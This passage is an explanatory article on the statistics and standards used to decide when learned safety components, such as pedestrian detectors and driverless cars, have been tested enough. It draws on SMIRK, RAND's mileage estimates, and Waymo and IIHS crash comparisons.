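# How much evidence is enough to sign off a learned component

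## What signing off a learned component involves

Sign-off is the decision that a product that could injure people has been tested enough to release. An accountable person or body makes this decision for a stated use, such as braking on country roads in daylight, rather than for braking in general. Engineers have decades of practice signing off software that people write line by line, but that practice is poorly suited to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data.

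A pedestrian detector in a car is a typical case. A camera takes ten or more pictures a second, and a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training, marks any person it finds in them. If a collision looks close, the car brakes. A missed pedestrian may die, but braking unnecessarily can also kill, by causing a rear-end crash. The engineer responsible for release has a trained network, good but imperfect test results, and a launch date. The engineer must decide whether testing can stop, even though another month of it would probably reveal another odd failure.

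Manufacturers rarely publish how they decide how much evidence is enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete worked example, consisting of an emergency-braking system called SMIRK and the safety case for its learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

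### The parts of the decision

A sign-off starts from a claim. SMIRK's claim is that the car brakes automatically if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. For the learned component, this becomes two narrower claims, that it recognises pedestrians whom the radar places less than four seconds from impact and that it rejects objects unlike those in its training data. Both hold only inside the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may work. SMIRK's domain covers only a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

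An acceptance criterion states a claim in a form that a test can show to be false. The table shows how SMIRK's developers scored four of its criteria, with the results on 208,884 simulated images held out from training. The anomaly check in the last column is a second network that discards detections that look unfamiliar.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
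| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails, with twice the permitted false positives, but passes with the anomaly check in place. The result in the last row depends on which limit is applied. Borg and colleagues' requirements allow at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but they scored the results against a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, which meets the scoring limit but not the requirement.

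None of these limits comes with a confidence level, which caps the chance that a component passes the test despite breaking the criterion. At 95% confidence, that chance is at most 5%. The size of the test set was determined by a scripted grid of pedestrian types, speeds, angles and distances, not by a stopping rule, which defines when to stop gathering evidence and accept or reject the component.

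Engineers from a firm that had no part in building the network led its testing. Three authors then agreed in an online meeting that the main system tests had passed. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A real vehicle programme cannot remove that record, because somebody has to answer for the decision. In the United States the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, while in Europe an authority has to approve an automated vehicle before it goes on sale.

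### Why code coverage says little here

For ordinary software, engineers can partly judge when to stop testing. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that runs that code, which makes any requirement without a test easy to spot. They also measure structural coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests have run. Neither practice yields a failure rate, but both help show when testing is unfinished, such as when the tests have never run a fifth of the branches.

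These measures provide almost no evidence about the detector. Its network contains about 7.5 million trained numbers, and nobody can identify which ones implement "recognise children". The surrounding code mostly multiplies and adds, in much the same order for every image, so a handful of pictures runs all of it, even if the trained numbers are replaced with random ones. In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten randomly picked inputs gave 100% code coverage for every network, including those for driving.

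Borg and colleagues traced their requirements to the data instead. A matrix links the safety requirements to rules about the images, which must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, standing still or running. This catches gaps that no code review would find, but it cannot make the specification complete. The US National Academies point out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so safety depends on assuming that the component behaves smoothly between the examples it was trained on. Formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, so sign-off has to rely on testing.

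Researchers have tried to build coverage measures that suit networks. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. The ten inputs that ran all the code in *DeepXplore* activated less than 34% of the neurons in any network and less than 4% in the driving networks, so the measure does at least distinguish a small test set from a large one. But in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two inputs were enough for full neuron coverage of a small network that reads handwritten digits.

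According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), the deeper problem is the assumption, carried over from ordinary software, that inputs which run the same code succeed or fail together, so one can represent the rest. Adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to provoke an error, break that assumption for networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites several studies that cast doubt on whether neuron coverage is even a good guide for generating tests. An engineer can still use either kind of coverage to spot an obviously thin test set, but not to estimate how often the detector will miss someone.

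### Failures per image, per encounter and per hour

That leaves measured performance, which depends heavily on whether misses are counted per image or per pedestrian. SMIRK's 7% limit on misses applies to single images. At ten images a second, a pedestrian in view for one second appears in ten images. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten would be 0.07<sup>10</sup>, about three in a trillion. But if the detector misses certain people in every image, the same 7% can mean that one pedestrian in fourteen goes unseen. The five-image criterion exists partly to catch such clusters of misses.

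The test images are also clustered, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. The 208,884 images come from 1,888 scripted scenarios, about 110 frames each, and show only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker. The effective sample size is closer to 1,888 for judging how often the detector fails a whole encounter, and closer to three for judging how well it handles different people.

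An encounter is an example of a demand, which is a single request for the component to act. Converting failures per demand into failures per hour or mile requires knowing how often demands occur. Suppose the radar flags a harmless object once an hour, for four seconds, so that the detector examines forty images, and suppose one false positive is enough to trigger the brakes. At SMIRK's limit of one false positive per thousand images, the car would brake unnecessarily about once in 25 hours of driving. On a busy street with ten such objects an hour, this would happen about every two and a half hours. The same component would brake more often there because its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, is different. A criterion per demand is therefore easier to test, though one per hour is closer to what the public experiences.

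### From a component's failure to harm

SMIRK's tests show that a component can fail without causing harm and that people can be hurt even when it works. The scoring counts a detection as a false positive if the box drawn around a real pedestrian overlaps the true outline too little, even though braking for that pedestrian would be correct. In 25 tests of the whole system with a pedestrian in the car's path, the detector found the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, but the car still hit two of them. One had started 20 metres away, running towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left the car no room to stop.

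*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that lead from a fault to an injury. A fault or a weakness in the design produces hazardous behaviour, such as failing to slow down. That behaviour becomes dangerous only if a pedestrian is nearby, and it causes injury only if nobody brings the situation under control. Each step has its own probability, so the evidence needed to sign off the detector depends on the rest of the car.

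Suppose, for example, that once every 10,000 hours a car meets a pedestrian whom the driver has not noticed, and the acceptance criterion allows one resulting collision every 10 million hours. The car may then miss one such pedestrian in 1,000. A detector working alone has to meet that figure. But suppose the car also has a thermal sensor that can trigger the brakes on its own and misses one pedestrian in 50. If the two fail independently, the detector may miss one in 20, since 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000. Far fewer tests are needed to show that the detector meets this looser figure.

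This reduction depends on the two sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinds both in one encounter in 2,000, that uses up half the allowance, and the detector may miss only about one in 40. If rain blinds both in one encounter in 1,000, the detector would have to be perfect. An engineer who relies on a backup therefore needs evidence about shared causes of failure as well as about each sensor.

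The effect of a second device also depends on whether it can start the braking or only veto it. The thermal sensor can start braking, so it reduces misses but adds its own false alarms. SMIRK's anomaly check can only veto braking, so it cut false positives to about a fourteenth but raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

### Where acceptance criteria come from

Borg and colleagues took their 93% criterion from a worked example in the guidance they were following, then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. For whole vehicles, the usual reference is a human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Nolte and colleagues found that one passage in the German rules allows the ordinary risk of local traffic, while another requires an improvement on human driving. Accident statistics include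 drunk and exhausted drivers, so matching a careful driver is harder than matching the average one. A careful driver's safety is also much harder to measure.

Car safety standards use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some remaining risk but does not itself set a numerical limit. United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles treat risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a vehicle driven competently and carefully by a person.

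Aviation regulators use a fixed rate for large aeroplanes. They expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. They derived this rate from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. Regulators then assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the 10<sup>-7</sup> among them. A fixed rate gives engineers a clear target, but tests alone can rarely show that a system meets it.

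British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, this has meant that a duty-holder must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A detector that performs as well as a careful driver could still fail this test if a cheap extra sensor would make it safer.

### How safe, and how sure

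All these criteria define how safe a component must be, but guidance for learned components tends to be vague about how sure anyone must be that the component meets them. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence that gives "sufficient confidence" across all defined operating scenarios, without a figure. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA list the kinds of evidence that aircraft certification would need but do not say how much is sufficient.

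A regulator can set a strict safety requirement while demanding little certainty that a car will reliably meet it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had long let cars pass the braking tests in its consumer ratings programme by meeting the requirement in five runs out of seven. When it wrote a binding rule in 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a dozen manufacturers, suppliers and trade groups supported repeated trials. NHTSA instead required the car to avoid any contact with the pedestrian dummy in a single run, because it held that a mature technology should not fail under ideal test conditions.

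Zero contact is the stricter safety standard, but one run is weak evidence that a car meets it. A car that hits the dummy on half of all runs has a 50% chance of passing a single run, but only a 23% chance of avoiding the dummy in at least five of seven runs. A good car can also fail, since one that avoids the dummy 95% of the time in each of 20 test conditions has only a 36% chance of passing a single run of all 20. NHTSA says it may repeat any test and expects a pass every time, which leaves manufacturers to establish how reliable their cars are and choose their own safety margin.

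Few cars were close to that standard when the agency set it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reported that 33 of 194 pedestrian-braking systems from model year 2023 avoided the dummy in every condition of its own daytime tests, and 12 of 114 did so at night. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

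## Counting miles or demands without failure

The most direct evidence that a component is reliable is a long run without failure. If a car drives a million miles and hits nobody, its chance of hitting somebody in the next mile is probably small. A formula gives the length of run needed to meet a given acceptance criterion. For rare failures, this is usually far longer than any test programme.

### The formula and the rule of three

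Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of its trials, where a trial can be a mile, an hour or a demand. It succeeds with probability R = 1 − p, so it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability R<sup>n</sup>. Now let p be the worst rate that the acceptance criterion allows. A component that is just over the limit has a chance of about R<sup>n</sup> of a clean run, and a worse component has a smaller chance. The confidence level C is one minus that chance:

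C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup>

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When p is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3. The required number of miles or demands without failure is therefore about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

In the earlier braking example, a detector working alone was allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. With an independent thermal sensor as backup, the detector was allowed to miss up to one in 20, and 59 encounters without a miss are enough. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the rule gives three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

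The 95% is the minimum chance that a component worse than the limit fails the test, not the probability that a component which passes meets the limit. Good components also often fail by bad luck. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. An engineer can reduce this risk at the same confidence by planning a longer test that allows one failure in 4.7/p trials, or two in 6.3/p.

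### How many miles for a driverless car

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied these methods to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They did the same calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

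| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11.3 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

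The 275 million miles in the first row comes from the rule of three, with p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, then the best known, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its death rate. If a test records x deaths, chance moves that count by about √x, and a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

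To show that the car is safer than human drivers, the test has to separate two rates, λ<sub>0</sub> for people and λ<sub>1</sub> for the car. The miles needed are

n = λ<sub>1</sub> × [1.645 / (λ<sub>0</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

where 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human one, this gives about 5 billion miles. But a test of that length has only 50% statistical power, which means that a car that really is 20% safer has an even chance of failing to show it. Raising the power to 80% adds 0.842 to the multiplier and brings the total to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years of driving. By then human drivers would have caused about 124 deaths and the car about 99.

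The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles for a car that is 5% safer. For a car that is 80% safer, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Over that distance, a human-level driver would have a 5% chance of two deaths or fewer, and the safer car an 87% chance. A developer might therefore be able to prove a very large gain over human drivers by counting deaths, but not a small one.

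The human benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known to keep the totals as low as possible. But one year's deaths give only an estimate of the rate, drivers leave many injuries and crashes unreported, and the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release. They recommended limited pilot services, with regulations that change as the results come in.

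### What a clean run predicts

RAND's totals describe what a finished test has shown, but an engineer about to sign off a component is more interested in what it will do next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answered this question for conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ. They then represented complete ignorance by giving every value of λ the same weight before the test. After a time t<sub>0</sub> without failure, high values of λ look unlikely, because they would probably have produced a failure by then. Averaging over the values that remain plausible, the probability of surviving a further time t is

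t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the probability of survival is one half. A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 91% chance of lasting another 100. For a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. For a 95% chance of surviving a given period, the failure-free run must be 19 times as long as the period.

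An observer with good reasons to trust the component can start from a more favourable belief, but the test then adds little. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone wants even odds that a component will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. The next section covers how an engineer might justify such a belief.

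Most components fail during testing, and engineers then repair them. Littlewood and Strigini use failure data from a military-style command and control system to show how the benefit of testing and repair declines. After selected failures, a statistical model estimated the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time as a multiple of that mean |
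|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the system less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

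A repair may also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, so the repaired software must run for a long time again before anyone can trust it as much as the old version.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing it on one computer would take an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, to produce one failure. Testing it on ten thousand computers at once would still take more than a century.

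Butler and Finelli also examined the usual proposal for avoiding such tests, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Like the backup braking sensor, this relies on the versions failing independently. But experiments had found that versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take more testing than is feasible.

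One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability. About 30,000 demands without failure can support a claim at that level, and an automated test rig can run that many.

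### Proven in use

Two engineering standards use the same arithmetic in their rules for components with a service history. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows an engineer to argue that a component is "proven in use". For equipment that acts only on demand, at the highest of the standard's four safety levels, its guidance gives 30,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. These figures are 3/p and 4.6/p, where p is that level's limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

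ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, requires 1.2 billion hours without a safety-related incident for its most critical class of component. That is enough to show, with only 70% confidence, that the rate is at most one incident per billion hours. If each car runs for an hour a day, 3.3 million cars accumulate the hours in a year. A manufacturer can therefore earn the credit for a mass-produced brake controller and carry it over to a new model, but cannot earn it for a component that has never been on sale.

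Both standards give credit for earlier service to a component that stays the same and runs in similar conditions. If the manufacturer changes the component, an engineer has to analyse whether the change affects safety. The engineer can often trace what a changed line of written code affects, but no such trace exists for a retrained network.

### Where the assumptions fail for learned components

All these calculations assume that the software does not change during the run, the test miles resemble future use, the trials are independent, and somebody notices every failure. These assumptions are often hard to meet with conventional software, and especially hard with learned components.

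Developers usually respond to a failure by adding examples of it to the training data and retraining the network. This can change every one of the network's millions of numbers, including those that helped it handle other situations well. Under a strict reading of the formula, the count must then restart from zero, which developers rarely accept. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash rates that combine the miles from all its software releases. As Waymo explains, splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, but the combined rate is an average over many versions of the software that doesn't include the one awaiting release.

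The conditions in which the miles are driven matter as much as the number of miles. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, and a network's behaviour away from its training data is even harder to predict. Waymo's current cities get very little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. A car that normally stays inside its operating domain can also leave it by mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of the company's crash reports, describes a routing error near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. It sent a Waymo onto a freeway before the car was cleared to drive on freeways, and the car could not continue and stopped in a traffic lane.

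Miles are not independent when one cause affects many of them at once. All the cars in a fleet may run the same network and depend on the same servers, so a thousand cars on the road during one storm or outage count as closer to one trial of that event than a thousand. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026. In April its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The crash rate per mile would not have revealed that the whole fleet could fail together.

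Perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook is that somebody notices every failure. A crash is obvious, but if a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, nobody will know unless someone checks the recording. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining reports that Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses while children were getting on or off. Nobody crashed in the January 2026 case it describes, so that drive would count as a success if only crashes were counted as failures.

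A crash can also be left out of the count. When the Waymo stopped on the freeway, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which its own car makes contact, to match the police data on them. This rule makes the comparison fairer overall, but it excludes this crash, which the Waymo helped cause by stopping in a bad place.

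### The forecast and the record

In 2016 nobody had a fleet that could drive 275 million miles in a reasonable time. Some years later, when Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. The arithmetic was reasonable, but the fleet later grew, which shortened the time needed.

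Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and was adding over 4 million a week. Three months later the total was 271.3 million, just short of RAND's 275 million. RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars would have driven about 22 million miles in a year, and Waymo now covers that in less than six weeks. At this pace, Waymo would still take more than 50 years to drive the 11.3 billion miles needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths.

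Waymo has instead shown much larger reductions in more common outcomes. Its data to June 2026 compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas and include crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

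The rates in the first row imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three is a small count, but chance cannot explain a gap this wide. The one-sided 95% upper limit on that count is just under eight, less than a seventh of 58.

Waymo itself calculated the figure of 58 for human drivers, and whether that figure is accurate is a separate question. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and total mileage in each area, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for those that people never report to the police.

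The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the crash reports that companies operating driverless cars must file with the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 incidents that were real crashes on public roads under automated control, they judged that 22% would or might have led a reasonable person to call.

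Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The judgement about police reports is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues probably erred against Waymo, since the federal data mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes the team classed as clearly reportable.

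The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but on very few miles. The San Francisco comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, using the whole urban area and not adjusting for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjusted figure is 6.71, about five times as high. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the IIHS method and 90% fewer by the company's.

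Some of the difference in injuries arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk. But airbags also deploy in empty Waymos, and crashes that deployed airbags fell by a similar proportion. The IIHS study is also not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

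Both comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. They do not establish whether the cars drive as well as a careful and competent driver, which is the standard in British law.

### What the record shows about deaths

The evidence on deaths alone is still inconclusive. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (January 2026) counted two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in the first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after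 being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's latest figures cover.

Comparing these crashes with human driving requires using the same unit for both. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, they have driven 200,000 miles per death but 100,000 miles per involvement in a fatal crash. The Argument estimates that American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death and 56 million per involvement. Counting involvements for Waymo but deaths for human drivers makes Waymo look worse than it is.

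The IIHS data provide a closer benchmark. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles to the end of 2024, but at the human rate there would be none over that distance about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal involvements. Waymo had at least two, and probably no more than three, since its total for serious injury or death is about three. At the human rate, there would be two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's cars may well cause fewer deaths, but neither count is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The calculation also assumes that the human rate from 2021–2024 applies to the cities and years that Waymo has added since.

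People disagree about how much this gap matters. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues partly from the sparse record of deaths. A reply in *The Argument* said that when an outcome is very rare, researchers normally study a more common one that is correlated with it, and that a car with far fewer serious crashes will very probably kill fewer people.

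That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that deaths fall by roughly the same proportion as injuries. Waymo's remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. The Waymo is probably the car in front in most of these rear-end crashes. Of the 78 injury or airbag crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. An 82% reduction in injuries is therefore good evidence that deaths have fallen, but it is a poor guide to the size of the fall.

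### Evidence that arrived after release

Waymo could not have used this record to decide whether to open its service. It launched the public service in Phoenix in 2020, and more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles date from 2025 and 2026. In 2020, its cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. Even if none of those miles had included a crash, the rule of three would have shown only that the crash rate was below about 40 per million miles, ten times the human rate of police-reported crashes. Showing fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, at the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, would have taken 14 million miles without such a crash.

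The same problem recurs with every new city and release. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles by March 2026 without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, but drivers no better than average would still have had none about 30% of the time. A software release that stayed in use from April to June 2026 would have covered about 51 million miles. If nobody had died, this would show only that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times RAND's benchmark.

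Waymo judges each release candidate in advance against criteria separate from its crash record, then uses the record to check that process. A large fleet makes the check fairly quick for common outcomes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet usually has about one airbag crash a week, and it would have about six if a new release drove like an average human. The company could detect such a change within a week or two and withdraw the release, but several people might already have been hurt.

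## Combining test results with earlier evidence

Before testing a braking system, an engineer already knows something about it. The design may include a simple backup that another team has checked line by line, and an earlier model may have been in service for years. The rule of three leaves out this evidence. The engineer can include it with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an explicit belief about the failure rate and revises that belief as test results come in.

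### Updating a belief about the failure rate

The belief is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior. The engineer uses Bayes' theorem to multiply the weight of each rate x by the probability of the observed results at that rate. For n trials without failure, that probability is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>, so high rates lose most of their weight, as in Littlewood and Strigini's forecast. The engineer then rescales the weights to add up to one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that this component meets the limit, which a classical confidence level does not.

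Few engineers hold a belief about every possible failure rate, so they usually choose a standard curve that makes the algebra easy, such as the beta distribution, as their prior. This choice can determine the answer when the data contain no failures, though it hardly matters when they contain hundreds. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider three beta priors for a protection system that may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. All three have an average failure rate of one in 10,000 and differ only in shape. The table shows the probability that the system meets its limit.

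| Prior | Before testing | After 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 80% | 27,400 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 86% | 20,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 98% | 4,800 |

An engineer using the last prior could stop after less than a fifth of the testing that the first one requires. Unless evidence supports the last prior's shape, the saving comes from a mathematically convenient assumption.

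### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use earlier evidence without choosing a full prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to driverless cars. The assessor states one main number, θ, the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The target is stricter than the acceptance criterion p because developers normally aim for better than the minimum. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the failure rate is no higher than p.

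For a test without failures, this worst prior has only two points. All of θ sits at ε, because a component that only just meets the target is the good component least likely to have a clean run. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, because a component that only just breaks the criterion is the bad component most likely to have one. Nothing lies between ε and p, since any weight there would support the claim. If c is the posterior probability that the component meets the criterion, then after n clean miles

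c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

When both rates are small, the last bracket is almost exactly e<sup>(p − ε)n</sup>. Taking logarithms gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues used RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for p and set a target a hundred times stricter. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1, so the test must roughly double the odds, which takes about 69 million miles without a death. The requirement is about 273 million miles with θ = 0.5, close to RAND's 275 million, and about 476 million with θ = 0.1.

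If the prior probability θ is 0.95 or more, the formula requires no testing, because the assessor already has the required probability. Just below that level, small increases in θ greatly reduce the driving required. For example, raising θ from 0.90 to 0.91 removes about 11 million miles. Most of the work of sign-off therefore shifts from driving to justifying θ.

The target makes much less difference. If the assessor claims only that the car is five times as safe as human drivers, rather than a hundred times, the driving required at θ = 0.9 rises from 69 million miles to 86 million. The modest claim is far easier to defend, but no clean run can then support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor has claimed nothing about lower rates.

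The same formula works for less extreme criteria. A pedestrian detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 1,000 needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss under the rule of three. If the assessor was 90% confident before testing that it misses at most one in 10,000, about 830 are enough.

### What the worst case leaves out

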